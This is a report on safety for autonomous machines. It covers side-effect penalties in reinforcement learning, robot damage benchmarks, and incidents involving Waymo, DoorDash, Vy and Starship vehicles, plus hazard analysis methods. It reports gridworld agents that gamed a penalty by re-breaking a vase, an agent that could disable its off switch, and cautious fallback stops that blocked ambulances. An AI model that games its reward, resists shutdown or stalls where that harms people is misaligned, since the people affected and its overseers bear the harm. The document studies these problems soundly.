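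Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure instead what the machine could still do afterwards. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses auxiliary goals, which the machine does not pursue but could. It penalises any action that changes how well the machine could pursue them. The reward for action a in state s becomes

R′(s,a) = R(s,a) − λ·Σ|Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,no action)|

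Here R is the task reward, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Qᵢ(s,a) is the total discounted reward the machine could still collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as it could. The penalty is meant to work because breaking an object makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designers forgot to write down.

Suppose the robot with the box has three auxiliary goals and can either push through the vase or go round it. The values are invented, and each option counts as a single decision.

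| | No action | Push through | Go round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q₁: carry the vase to a table | 8 | 0 | 7.8 |
| Q₂: keep the floor dry | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Q₃: return to the charger | 6 | 6 | 5.8 |
| Sum of absolute changes | 0 | 11 | 0.4 |
| Task reward | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

With λ = 0.05, the adjusted rewards are

push through: 1 − 0.05 × 11 = 0.45

go round: 0.9 − 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.88

The robot now goes around the vase, although nobody specified that breaking vases is bad. Turner and colleagues also divide the sum by ΣQᵢ(s,no action), which is 20 here, so that λ does not depend on the scale of the auxiliary rewards.

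The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. If a robot disables its off switch, it can pursue every goal for longer than if people had shut it down, and a penalty on losses alone would not count that gain.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares, with at most 20 steps per run and randomly generated auxiliary goals. An ordinary learner pushed a crate into a corner from which it couldn't be retrieved, and bumped into a pacing human. The full method avoided both and achieved the best possible outcome in all five worlds. Five random goals were enough for it to do so in the crate world.

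### Where the penalty breaks down

The effect of penalizing side effects depends on the baseline the designer chooses for comparison. One gridworld contains a vase on a conveyor belt, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it before it falls off the end. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, the intact vase counted as a deviation, so the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. In another gridworld, where the baseline was the starting state, the agent blocked a pallet on its way to a person because the delivery would have changed that state.

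The formula above compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, which avoids both errors. But it can underestimate effects that take several steps to appear, so the version that succeeded in all five worlds looked nine steps ahead using a perfect model of its surroundings, which no real robot has. A version without such a model failed the off-switch test. The formula also assumes that doing nothing is harmless. Amodei and colleagues note that it may not be for a robot carrying a heavy box, and a drone in flight would fall if it switched off its motors.

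The weight λ is also hard to choose. In the example, the robot breaks the vase if λ is below about 0.0094. Above 2.25, even the detour is worth less than standing still, so the robot never delivers the box. A designer can calculate this range only because the table lists every value. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the machine does its job, so that its first errors are at least cautious ones. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes adjusting λ during operation, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Because the guarantee covers many decisions together, any single decision could still cause damage.

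The penalty can fail completely if the auxiliary goals are badly chosen. If the charger goal is the only auxiliary goal in the example, pushing through the vase causes no change that the penalty measures, while the detour causes a change of 0.2. The robot then breaks the vase whatever the value of λ.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried the method in SafeLife, a much larger game world in which patterns of cells grow and die. The agent earned rewards for building or removing certain cells, and the team counted damage to green patterns, which did not affect the reward. In the four tasks, the penalty reduced side effects to about 28%, 39%, 63% and 75% of what the same learning algorithm caused without it, and lowered task reward in one. A cruder penalty on every changed cell prevented more damage in two tasks but lowered the reward.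 A single auxiliary goal worked well, while four or eight did worse. More goals had helped in the gridworlds, and the team could not explain the difference. The agent stopped moving when λ was high.

None of this involved a physical machine, and Saisubramanian and colleagues note that research on side effects has relied on such toy domains. They add that these methods assume a machine's internal description of the world is detailed enough to register the changes the machine causes. If a vacuum cleaner's software classifies hair as dust, all its auxiliary values may stay the same when it swallows a sleeping person's hair. Turner and colleagues warn against relying blindly on even a well-tested penalty. The penalty also does not prevent serious mistakes during training.

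### Robots that follow written instructions

Many recent robot controllers are vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Most of them learn by copying recorded demonstrations rather than by collecting rewards, but their training objectives still leave out side effects. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that training minimises errors in the robot's movements or end positions, and that the usual tests check only whether the robot reached the goal. Neither accounts for how hard the arm hits other objects on the way, such as a cupboard.

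Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, built a benchmark of 32 simulated household tasks, most of which offer a tempting shortcut that causes damage. Every object starts with a health of 100 and loses health through force, heat, cold or liquid. For force, the loss at each time step is

damage = Λ·max(load − threshold, 0)

where the threshold and Λ describe how fragile the object is. An object with a threshold of 20 and a Λ of 2 loses 20 points under a load of 30 and nothing under a load of 19.

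Balaji and colleagues ran Nvidia's GR00T model on eight tasks without further training. On average, it completed 60% of its runs, but only 11% without any damage. It opened a microwave door in 92% of runs, but only 4% without damage. It lit a wood fire in 60% of runs, but never without damage. The percentages for single tasks are rough because they come from few runs. They report 30 runs per task, but all the single-task percentages are multiples of four, which fits 25 runs better.

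Subtracting the damage score from the task reward during training raised safe completion from 20% to 100% when the robot moved a cup of water, but only from 13% to 33% when it shelved a cereal box. This generalizes the vase penalty by using one formula for every object in the room. However, a person still has to enter the thresholds for each object by hand, and the formula doesn't protect objects that nobody has entered.

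The team then tested two controllers on a real robot arm, with the cereal box next to fragile objects and a cup of water next to a laptop. One controller had learned from ordinary demonstrations, and the other had learned after the team removed every demonstration in which an object's simulated health fell below 95. In 20 trials each, the first completed the task 14 times and the second 15 times, so measuring task success alone would hardly distinguish them. But the first completed the task safely only once, compared with 13 times for the second. The team judged damage by eye and gave the controllers the objects' positions directly instead of having them work from camera images.

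Fan and colleagues left existing benchmarks unchanged and added safety rules to 58 simulated tabletop and kitchen tasks. A run counts as unsafe if, for example, contact force exceeds 200 newtons, an object unrelated to the task moves more than 5 millimetres, or a carried object tilts more than 15 degrees. The rules apply only where they make sense, so a robot may tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

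The researchers tested 24 controllers. On the tabletop tasks, 15 of 18 succeeded in more than 90% of runs, yet 18% to 28% of their runs broke at least one rule. In the kitchen, 38% to 56% of each controller's successful runs broke at least one rule. Five of the kitchen controllers faced the same starting conditions. Their success rates ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, but their share of safe runs stayed between 48.9% and 52.0%, so better task performance brought no gain in safety. Further training on pairs of successful runs, one safe and one unsafe, raised one controller's share of safe runs on a set of tabletop tasks from 85.0% to an average of 90.8%.

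How alarming these figures are depends on the limits. Moving a salt shaker by 6 millimetres breaks a rule but harms nobody. The 200-newton limit, however, may be too loose for fragile objects, because it comes from a specification for contact between robots and people, and an egg breaks under far less force. In one kitchen task, taking an object out of a drawer and putting it on the counter, every successful run of every controller broke a rule. Fan and colleagues do not settle whether the task as set requires such contact or the rule is too strict. When they varied the limits moderately, the ranking of the controllers changed little, so the ranking is more reliable than the rates. Their simulator computes brief impacts inaccurately, and its scenes contain no people. On a real robot arm, they found four unsafe runs among 26 successful ones, but they applied only two of their eight kinds of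 rule and judged the runs from video.

A controller can also cause damage and fail its task at the same time. *VLSA* (2025) reports tests in which controllers knocked over obstacles, which then hid the object they had to fetch. Ordinary success scores count such cases as failed tasks but don't record the damage. For robots that navigate a building by written instructions, *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) notes that the usual scores cover arrival, path length and similarity to a reference route, but not collisions. Its own benchmark counts contacts with the environment.

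All four works record physical events, mostly in simulation. Other tests assess only a model's answers or plans, and Odinokov and Yavorskiy summarise two of them. ASIMOV-2.0, from Google DeepMind, draws on injury reports and safety standards. Every model tested violated at least 30% of the constraints when a task involved the robot's physical limits, physics and visual cues together. In SAFER, a language model checks another model's plans against 15 risk criteria, such as spatial conflicts and missing preconditions.

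Tests of this kind can catch a dangerous plan before anything moves, but they can't show how the robot will carry out a harmless one. "Put the cereal box on the shelf" would pass any such test, yet in the trial by Balaji and colleagues, the arm's path to the shelf caused the damage.

### The can and the table edge

Both simulation benchmarks depend on someone having turned "do no damage" into numbers. Odinokov and Yavorskiy's kindergarten example shows how to do this for one rule, "put things down safely". Because a tester can't measure that rule directly, they start from what could happen to a child near the table, identify a falling can as the hazard, and use the kindergarten's minimum distance of 10 centimetres from the edge. They would then build a simulated classroom, vary the tables, the weight of the can and the lighting, and label each placement "safe" or "edge violation" according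 to its distance from the edge. They would use the labelled scenes to train the robot to recognise table edges and to override its own plan when a placement would break the rule. They present the example as an illustration and report no test of it.

Before anyone can test the rule, it still needs to specify which point on an object to measure from and how much error to allow for. A drinks can is about 6.6 centimetres wide, so if the robot measures from the can's centre, a can that just complies has its rim only 6.7 centimetres from the edge. If the robot's placements scatter around its target with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, aiming for exactly 10 centimetres puts half of them too close. Aiming for 12 centimetres reduces that to about 2%.

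Odinokov and Yavorskiy describe the 10 centimetres as a buffer against unpredictable movement but don't derive the number. A simple calculation shows how a team might check it. An object that starts to slide at speed v on a surface with friction coefficient μ stops after

d = v²/(2·μ·g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With a friction coefficient of 0.3, a can 10 centimetres from the edge stays on the table if the bump sets it sliding at up to 0.77 metres per second. At 2 centimetres the limit is 0.34. The team could measure how hard children bump into tables and set the distance accordingly. A can that tips over and rolls goes further than the formula predicts.

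Even a well-chosen distance from the edge covers only one way of getting hurt. Odinokov and Yavorskiy also list spilled liquid and a child who suddenly reaches for the can, but their rule measures neither. It labels a bowl of hot soup 12 centimetres from the edge "safe", and does the same for a can on a tablecloth that a toddler can pull. Each of these dangers needs its own rule, and the rules can conflict. Moving the soup to the middle of the table protects it from bumps, but a child who wants it then has to lean or climb further across.

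## How stopping, braking and blocking affect traffic and emergency services

A fallback stop on a street can protect people from one danger and create another. A stationary car can't run anyone over, so stopping protects its passengers and the people just in front of it. But the drivers behind have to brake or swerve, and an ambulance may be unable to get past.

Even a short stop on a busy street can cause a long queue, though the stopped car itself is undamaged. Suppose 600 cars an hour use a single lane and one car blocks it. Ten cars join the queue each minute, and at 7 metres each they fill 70 metres of road. After two minutes the queue is 140 metres long, roughly a city block, and may start to obstruct the previous junction.

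### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. According to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a Waymo blog post published three days later, a car may also request confirmation from remote assistance before crossing. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small, and says they worked during smaller outages. This time its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and cars stood still while they waited for an answer.

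The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, says more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) adds that these cars were stalled for two minutes or more. Waymo had only about 3,000 cars nationwide at the time of KQED's report, so the figure may count stops, with some cars included more than once. If so, there was about one long stop for every five dark signals crossed, although some cars probably stalled behind other cars and not at a signal.

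At least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. SFCTA's summary doesn't say whether the delays worsened the fires or anyone's injuries.

Waymo runs a telephone hotline for police, firefighters and ambulance crews who need one of its cars moved. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's emergency dispatchers called it 31 times that day and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. A dispatcher on hold with Waymo has less time for other emergencies. The fire department's deputy chief, Patrick Rabbitt, said that even when firefighters get through, the remote staff sometimes can't move the car. SFCTA counted at least 63 times when workers had to fetch cars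 by hand. Waymo told KQED that its own crews or tow trucks retrieved cars 62 times and that first responders moved two cars.

In its post, Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the size of the outage and the number of dead traffic lights, and says only that its cars' slow responses contributed in some cases. This explanation has some merit, because human drivers jammed the same streets and police had to direct traffic by hand. No published estimate separates the delay Waymo's cars caused from the delay that would have happened anyway. This uncertainty doesn't apply to the ambulance and the fire crews, because the city traced those obstructions to particular cars.

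Waymo and the mayor also describe the end of the disruption differently. Waymo writes that it paused its service as officials urged residents to stay off the streets, then told its cars to park and returned them to their depots in waves. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had contacted Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be removed, according to KTVU.

Before Waymo published its explanation, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggested three possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, labelling them as speculation. The power cut might have brought down the mobile networks, the cars might have rejected every manoeuvre that remote staff suggested, or Waymo's system for sorting and assigning requests might have worked poorly when there were more than staff could answer. The backlog that Waymo later described makes a complete loss of contact unlikely and fits a problem with handling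 requests, though Waymo didn't explain in its post how it sorted them.

Smith also questions whether a car that waits like this counts as fully automated. On the engineering body SAE's automation scale, a level 4 vehicle must reach a fallback stop without human help, while a level 3 vehicle may rely on a person to take over. Smith thinks level 3 is arguably the better label for a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, as no human driver would, until someone advises it. He has argued for four years that SAE's standard should set minimum requirements for an acceptable fallback stop. The United Nations guidance described earlier, by contrast, accepts the traffic lane as a possible stopping place.

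### What the city hearing established

A committee of the city's Board of Supervisors questioned Waymo on 2 March 2026. Waymo apologised and blamed the delays on the surge in requests from the cars, which had also slowed the hotline. Its representatives agreed with the city that the company relies too much on first responders to move disabled cars. Sam Cooper, who manages incident response at Waymo, said of the long waits that the company "did not perform well".

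Waymo said its software updates give the whole fleet information about regional outages, so that cars cross junctions where the traffic lights are out "more decisively". It also said it had trained its hotline staff better, improved staffing for large incidents, set up a way to rank problems by urgency, and made sure that a line to the city stays open during large events.

The supervisors learned less about whether these changes would be enough. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined to disclose how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote staff it has relative to its fleet, and when it would have more capacity. KQED reports 70 remote operators for the fleet of about 3,000, but not how many were working that evening. Cooper could not say how many people Waymo had added for surges. The fire and emergency departments wanted Waymo's software to receive their "avoid the area"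 notices directly, but he did not commit to that.

From 1 July 2026, a California law, AB 1777, requires operators to staff a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. The dispatcher on 20 December waited more than a hundred times as long. However, a faster hotline won't clear a street if the person who answers can't move the car.

### A backlog in numbers

A simple model with invented numbers shows how a help desk that copes easily on most days can fail within an hour. Suppose 30 staff can each answer 20 requests an hour, or 600 in total, and the fleet sends 300 an hour on an ordinary evening. If those requests arrive independently, the chance that a request has to wait is below 1 in 2,000, according to standard queueing formulas.

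During a blackout the fleet sends 1,200 an hour. The staff still clear 600, so after one hour another 600 are waiting, and a car that sends a request at that moment waits a further hour. If a requests arrive per hour, the staff can clear c, and a is larger than c, then after t hours

backlog = (a − c)·t

wait for a new request = (a/c − 1)·t

| Requests per hour | Waiting after one hour | Wait for a new request |
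|---|---|---|
| 300 | almost none | almost none |
| 660 | 60 | 6 minutes |
| 900 | 300 | 30 minutes |
| 1,200 | 600 | 1 hour |
| 1,800 | 1,200 | 2 hours |

Delays stay short until demand comes close to the staff's capacity. Beyond that point, they grow for as long as the surge lasts. Waymo's good experience with smaller outages was therefore weak evidence about a large one, since an outage that causes 500 requests an hour would produce delays nearly as short as one that causes 100. Delays also continue after the power returns. If it returns after an hour and demand falls back to 300 requests an hour, the staff can reduce the backlog by only 300 requests an hour and need two more hours to clear it.

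The model is too pessimistic about the backlog, which can't grow beyond the number of cars in the area because a waiting car sends no further requests. But it also assumes, too optimistically, that every answer solves the problem. Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. A worker may clear a car to proceed and find that it can't move until somebody has dealt with the car in front. Smith suspects that this is hard to manage when software and staff handle each car as if it were alone on the road.

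An operator can hire more people. A staff of sixty would just keep up with the blackout, but most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary evening. The operator can also change the cars' software so that they request human checks less often, as Waymo did. Suppose the 1,200 requests come from cars that cross 6,000 dark signals an hour and request a check at one in five. If an update reduces that to one in twenty, only 300 requests remain and the backlog never forms, but cars make 900 more crossings an hour without a human check. If checks catch one bad decision in every 10,000 crossings, the update lets through about one more every 11 hours of blackout. Whether preventing 600 blocked cars justifies this depends on how bad the decisions are, and a company can only judge that if it has recorded what its staff overruled.

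Sorting requests by urgency costs less than either. With 30 people at work, someone becomes free every six seconds on average. If staff always take a car blocking an ambulance first, that car waits only seconds, even with 600 others in the queue. But the staff have to know which car it is. The ambulance crew could tell them by phone, so it mattered a lot that the same surge had also tied up the hotline.

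### Why tests of a single car miss the problem

An engineer could switch off a traffic light on a test track and send a car towards it a thousand times. Each time, the car would stop, send a request, get an answer within seconds from someone with nothing else to do, and drive on. The car would pass every run, which would show that it can handle a dark signal but not how long it would wait on public roads. That wait depends on what other cars are doing at the same moment.

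Adding up the results for many single cars doesn't show how high demand could rise. In the invented example, if the 300 requests an hour were independent, their standard deviation would be about 17, the square root of 300. A planner could then reasonably regard a capacity of 600 as wasteful, since it is more than 17 standard deviations above the average. The average is correct, but cars don't run into difficulty independently when the traffic lights go out, because the outage affects many of them at once.

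The cars run the same software, so a power cut that knocks out traffic signals can make hundreds of them uncertain within minutes. They also rely on the same staff for help, so one car's request can delay help for another. Because they share the streets, a car that waits can block another. Human drivers face the same dark signals, but each decides alone when to go, so a confused driver holds up the street without slowing anyone else's decision.

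Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, told the supervisors that the company analyses demand for remote assistance in detail and can increase supply to match. This should work for a busy Friday or a gradual expansion, but a power cut probably raises demand faster than extra staff can log in.

A test must include the staff to reveal the problem. The operator could send its assistance centre simulated requests at several times the usual rate, let waiting cars obstruct one another in the simulation, and have someone call the hotline at the same time. Smith points out that an advisory committee to the US Department of Transportation recommended scenario planning and emergency plans in late 2024, before the blackout. He and Matt Wansley had called for plans that cover overwhelmed remote staff, lost communications and roads blocked by automated vehicles, and wanted local officials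 to take part.

Waymo told KQED that its cars have 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in San Francisco. The claim may well be right, and if so, the benefit is large. But it doesn't show how the cars affect emergency services, because crash statistics don't include a patient who waits 40 minutes for an ambulance.

### NHTSA's letter on first responders

On 1 March 2026, the day before the San Francisco hearing, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin. Austin officials later said at least five driverless cars had partly blocked ambulances, according to Expansión's *Debut y choque* (2026), which relays a local news report.

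On 8 July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of the US road safety regulator NHTSA, wrote to the developers of driverless vehicles about a "clear pattern" of the vehicles interfering with police and other first responders (NHTSA, 2026). In the incidents NHTSA had documented, vehicles drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison wrote that a vehicle that can't deal safely with first responders is a danger to the general public, and that human drivers who obstruct first responders face fines and even jail.

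He classed the problem as a functional insufficiency and rejected the term "edge case", which developers use for a rare or extreme situation at the margin of what they designed for. Calling it an edge case makes it easier for them to put off the work, since resources normally go first to everyday situations. Calling it a functional insufficiency places the fault in the design, which has to cope with situations the vehicle is bound to meet.

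Morrison argues that emergency scenes aren't rare, which is easy to see for a fleet. Suppose a car comes across one only once in 1,000 hours of driving. An engineer who rides along for a month might never see one, but a fleet of 3,000 such cars, each driving ten hours a day, would come across 30 a day.

A developer could reply that each emergency scene is unusual in its own way. A police officer may wave traffic through a red light at one scene and send it back at the next. The letter's point about how often these scenes occur doesn't make handling them any easier, but it does weaken the case for operating in a city before that problem is solved.

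Morrison's letter names no company and gives no number of incidents, so it can't be used to compare developers or work out how often interference occurs per mile. It creates no new rule, but Morrison called on developers to focus their resources on the problem immediately and mentioned NHTSA's existing enforcement powers. He said the agency would schedule meetings by the end of July to hear their solutions. NHTSA's accompanying press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, adds that the agency has begun drafting its first major safety guidance for these developers since 2017.

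### A delivery robot inside a police cordon

On 15 June 2026, three weeks before the letter, a DoorDash delivery robot called Dot drove into the scene of a possible weapons incident that police were handling in Chandler, Arizona. Geo News (2026), relaying the local station 12 News, reports that officers had set up a clear perimeter and that the robot did not turn back when they warned it. The police had to contact DoorDash. A technician came to the scene, and the robot left in a truck.

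A DoorDash spokesperson said that Dot had "stopped and waited safely while authorities managed the scene". This confirms that the robot was there and stopped, but leaves open whether it had driven past officers first, so both accounts can be true. Stopping in a confusing situation is sensible on an ordinary pavement, but inside a police cordon it leaves an obstacle that nobody present can command to move, and removing it means sending another civilian towards a possible weapon.

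The Chandler robot caused trouble by stopping in the wrong place, with no fleet or backlog involved. A test with police tape and an actor in uniform could have caught this if it checked where the robot stopped. DoorDash's description suggests that the robot would have passed a test that only checked whether it stopped.

### A bus that braked in front of a tram

In Gothenburg, the danger came from how quickly a self-driving bus slowed down. On 25 May 2026 the regional transport authority, Västtrafik, opened a trial bus line to passengers. Vy operated the line, using a bus from the Turkish maker Karsan with a safety driver on board. About an hour after the bus's first trip with passengers, a tram ran into the back of it.

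The Machine Record's *A tram ran into the back of Vy's autonomous bus in Gothenburg*, an entry in an incident register, summarises Vy's internal investigation, which the Swedish transport agency, Transportstyrelsen, released in November. An amphibious tour bus was approaching from the opposite direction, and the safety driver on Vy's bus braked lightly. When the tour bus came near the middle of the road, the automated system braked Vy's bus from 27 km/h to a standstill within 2.84 seconds. A tram following about 12 metres behind at 28 km/h was still travelling at about 22 km/h when it hit the bus. Nobody was seriously hurt, though passengers chose to go to emergency care for a check.

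These figures allow a rough reconstruction, if the bus braked evenly and the 12 metres were the gap when it began.

average deceleration of the bus = 7.5 m/s ÷ 2.84 s ≈ 2.6 m/s²

distance the bus needed to stop = 7.5 m/s × 2.84 s ÷ 2 ≈ 10.7 m

The tram therefore had about 22.7 metres in which to stop. At 28 km/h, it would travel 11.7 metres before the brakes took effect if the driver took 1.5 seconds to react. To stop in the remaining 11 metres, it would have had to slow at 2.8 m/s², a little harder than the bus. Most trams can brake that hard only with their emergency brakes, and they can't steer around an obstacle.

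Karsan says its system followed the safety protocols and the tram was too close, according to magyarbusz.info's *Swedish Transport Authority Halts Gothenburg Autonomous Bus Project* (2026). Vy's investigators agreed that the tram probably didn't keep enough distance but added that the bus's hard braking may have disrupted traffic. The reconstruction supports both views. A gap of a second and a half was too short for this stop, but it might have been enough if the bus had braked more gently for a vehicle that was still in its own lane. BB.LV's *Not far gone* (2026) reports that a banner on the back of the bus asked others to keep their distance because it might brake suddenly, so whoever put it there knew about the hazard and left the drivers behind to deal with it.

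magyarbusz.info reports that Vy, too, had already identified this kind of traffic situation in its risk assessment. Its main protection was that the safety driver would take over, which did not happen. The driver would have had 2.84 seconds to notice the braking, judge it unnecessary and override it, so the measure could really only work if the driver took control before the tour bus arrived.

Transportstyrelsen revoked the permit, and one of its investigators said the crash was only part of the reason, according to Omni's *Självkörande buss i Göteborg får tillståndet indraget efter krock*. Before the line opened, the agency had found weaknesses in the bus's behaviour and in the safety driver's ability to intervene, and it concluded that later modifications had not fixed them. In September Västtrafik ended the trial for good. Its development manager said traffic in central Gothenburg was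 too complex for the current technology, according to Bussmagasinet's *Slut men ändå inte för självkörande i väst* (2026). The same type of bus has run in Stavanger, Norway, for years and was approved in spring 2026 to operate without a safety driver, so the verdict applies to the bus on that route more than to the bus in general.

### A red light in Tallinn

At about 6 p.m. on Monday, 26 October 2026, a Bolt delivery robot built by Starship Technologies drove onto a pedestrian crossing in central Tallinn in front of a city bus. The driver braked sharply and standing passengers fell, but the bus still hit the robot and pushed it along the road. Video from the bus shows the collision. The municipal transport company TLT said that the robot had crossed on red and that up to nine people were injured, according to ERR News' *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in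 Tallinn*.

Starship has in effect accepted the first claim. El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* reports that Starship's head of operations, Pepe Aaviksoo, said darkness and a lit billboard behind the traffic lights may have confused the system. The pedestrian and vehicle signals also lined up from the robot's position, which made them harder to tell apart. He added that the light sensor had not worked properly and that the lack of oncoming vehicles may have influenced the robot's decision to cross.

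The number of injured is less certain. ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety* reports that no passenger wanted an ambulance when the driver asked, and the bus continued on its route. One passenger later complained to TLT about their health. TLT's figure may still be right, since people often notice injuries from a fall only hours later, but no medical source has confirmed it in these reports.

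TLT also said that the robot fled, which Aaviksoo disputes. He said the robot contacted Starship's office staff, who moved it to the kerb, where it stayed for about ten minutes. TLT reported the crash to the police. Starship opened an internal inquiry that was still running when Aaviksoo spoke, so the billboard explanation is the company's preliminary view, not an official finding. According to *Робот Starship попал в аварию и «сбежал» с места ДТП* (2026), Starship meanwhile changed its routes to avoid the crossing and announced software changes.

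Starship's robots had passed this crossing more than 4,000 times without trouble, Aaviksoo said in Rhein-Zeitung's *Lieferroboter baut Unfall mit Bus und fährt weiter* (2026). That total matters less than how many of those crossings took place in the dark, with the billboard lit and no cars approaching. Estonia had put its clocks back the day before, which moved that part of the rush hour into full darkness. A daytime check of the site would have missed these conditions.

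The robot weighed little and did the bus hardly any damage. The braking hurt the passengers who fell, and the driver would have braked just as hard if the robot had got out of the way in time, but then there would have been no collision to record. Even after the collision, Starship's staff treated the matter as closed because the bus drove off and no police or ambulance arrived. Estonian rules require an operator to alert the emergency services if it can recognise that someone has been hurt, for example through a camera, but a camera on a robot at the kerb is unlikely to show passengers on the floor of a bus.

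## Finding hazards by analysis before anything is tested

Vy had foreseen the kind of traffic situation in which the tram hit its bus. A team finds such situations through hazard analysis, a structured search on paper for ways a machine could do harm. The team usually fills in a table and can start before the machine exists. Safety standards often require this analysis.

The example here is an invented robot that carries medicines and linen between hospital wards. It is 0.7 metres wide and drives at 0.8 metres per second. A learned controller steers it around people and stops it when its confidence is low. The main corridor is 2.4 metres wide. Magnets hold the fire doors open until an alarm sounds, the robot calls the lifts by radio, and patient monitors stand near the ward doors. Emergency teams run through this corridor with a bed and staff on both sides, which takes up 1.9 metres of its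 width.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts. For each part, the team writes down how it could fail, why, and what would happen next. Many versions add three ratings from 1 to 10 for the severity of the effect, how often the cause occurs and how hard the fault is to detect in time. A row for the hospital robot might look like this:

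| Part and function | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel brake, holds the robot on a ramp | Does not engage | Worn lining | Robot rolls into a person | 8 | 3 | 4 | 96 |

A sensor that measures brake wear might lower the detection rating to 2, which would halve the product to 48. FMEA suits the brake well because engineers know how linings wear and the supplier has test data. Teams usually do FMEA late because they need a detailed design to know what the parts are.

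Now suppose an emergency team runs towards the robot. The sensors detect the people, the controller commands a stop, and the brakes hold. The robot stands 10 centimetres from the wall and leaves a gap of 1.6 metres, 30 centimetres too narrow for the bed. The analysts have no row for this, because each row starts with a failure and nothing has failed. They might enter "robot stops without reason", but then they would look for a faulty sensor.

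Leveson and Thomas attribute this gap to dividing a system into parts and analysing each one separately. This works if each part behaves the same alone as in the whole, and if no feedback loops connect the parts. They think these conditions hold closely enough for older electromechanical machines, but not for machines that depend heavily on software.

An analyst can widen the table by entering tasks instead of parts. Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues (2014), in *Environmental Hazard Analysis*, describe such a table for a remotely steered search-and-rescue robot. In one entry, the operator sends the robot somewhere, but its obstacle avoidance stops it from going. A sensor may be faulty, but the operator may also not know what is in the way. So an FMEA can include harmful interactions between working parts if the analyst thinks of them, though the method gives little help in finding them.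 The interaction in this example also involves only the robot and its operator, both of which are in the task description.

### Listing what the robot may meet

Dogramadzi and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory developed their own method after an established one disappointed them. In six sessions between April and June 2011, they analysed a design for a robot waiter that fetches drinks. They applied guidewords to each task, such as "omission" for a service that does not happen and "late" for one that happens too late. This produced useful requirements, including a proximity sensor to keep the arm from hitting the bar.

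But the discussion kept moving from the robot's faults to what was in the room. If the robot crosses the room too fast, the harm depends on whether it hits a chair or a child, but the guidewords didn't prompt the team to consider either. The table included only the outside objects that the task mentioned. The team warns that a guideword list that looks complete may mislead manufacturers into thinking their analysis is complete too.

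Dogramadzi and colleagues distinguish mission tasks, such as delivering a drink, from non-mission tasks, which a robot must perform just to be in a place without causing accidents. They suspect that non-mission tasks are most of what an autonomous robot must be able to do. Earlier analyses of robots largely overlooked these tasks. One, of a walking aid that drives itself across a room to a seated person, listed no hazards from things in the room unrelated to the task.

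In environmental hazard analysis, the team lists everything the robot may meet, whether or not its task mentions it. It then asks how each encounter should go, how it could go wrong, what would follow and what could prevent it. The list has three groups:

- features of the place itself, such as areas, floor surfaces, doors and lighting
- obstacles and simple objects, which the method sorts by shape into points, lines, surfaces and volumes
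- agents, which move with a purpose: automatic systems, other robots, animals and people

Sorting objects by shape seems odd at first. The reasoning is that a list of named objects never ends, but every object has some shape. For the hospital robot, a few entries might read:

| What the robot meets | Category | What the encounter could do |
|---|---|---|
| Freshly mopped floor | Surface | The wheels slip, and the robot misjudges its position |
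| Infusion tube | Line | The robot clears the stand but catches the tube |
| Patient monitor | Point | Radio or motor noise disturbs the reading |
| Fire door | Feature of the place | The robot waits in the doorway, and the door can't close |
| Lift | Automatic system | The robot occupies it when staff need it for a patient |
| Second delivery robot | Other robot | Each waits for the other to move |
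| Emergency team | People | The robot stops in their way |

The robot's task description would mention the lift and probably the doors. It would have no reason to mention the tube or the monitor.

### The Bristol trials

Dogramadzi and colleagues tried the method on three robots. At a workshop in September 2011, four people applied it to the robot waiter for less than two hours. They noted that water or broken glass on the floor could make the robot slip and fall, and that a doorstep could tip it over onto people. Slipping wheels would also make its estimate of its position less accurate.

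Participants at the same workshop analysed the search-and-rescue robot. They found that it could drive over an edge and injure people below, and proposed remedies ranging from better sensors to an explosive bolt that would anchor the robot as it fell. They said the method had made them consider things they might otherwise have missed. But they needed help from the method's inventors, and one session became "a little chaotic" because the instructions were unclear about the order for filling in the table. Nobody on the rescue project knew enough about rescue work to judge whether the participants had identified the right hazards.

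In the most extensive trial, a master's student in 2012 analyzed a robot that guides elderly people around a care home. The student's list included full-height mirrors, fire sprinklers, beads on the floor, guide dogs, medical staff who run, and children who play with the robot. The entry for a staircase has a dozen safety measures, from a baby gate to a sensor that points at the floor.

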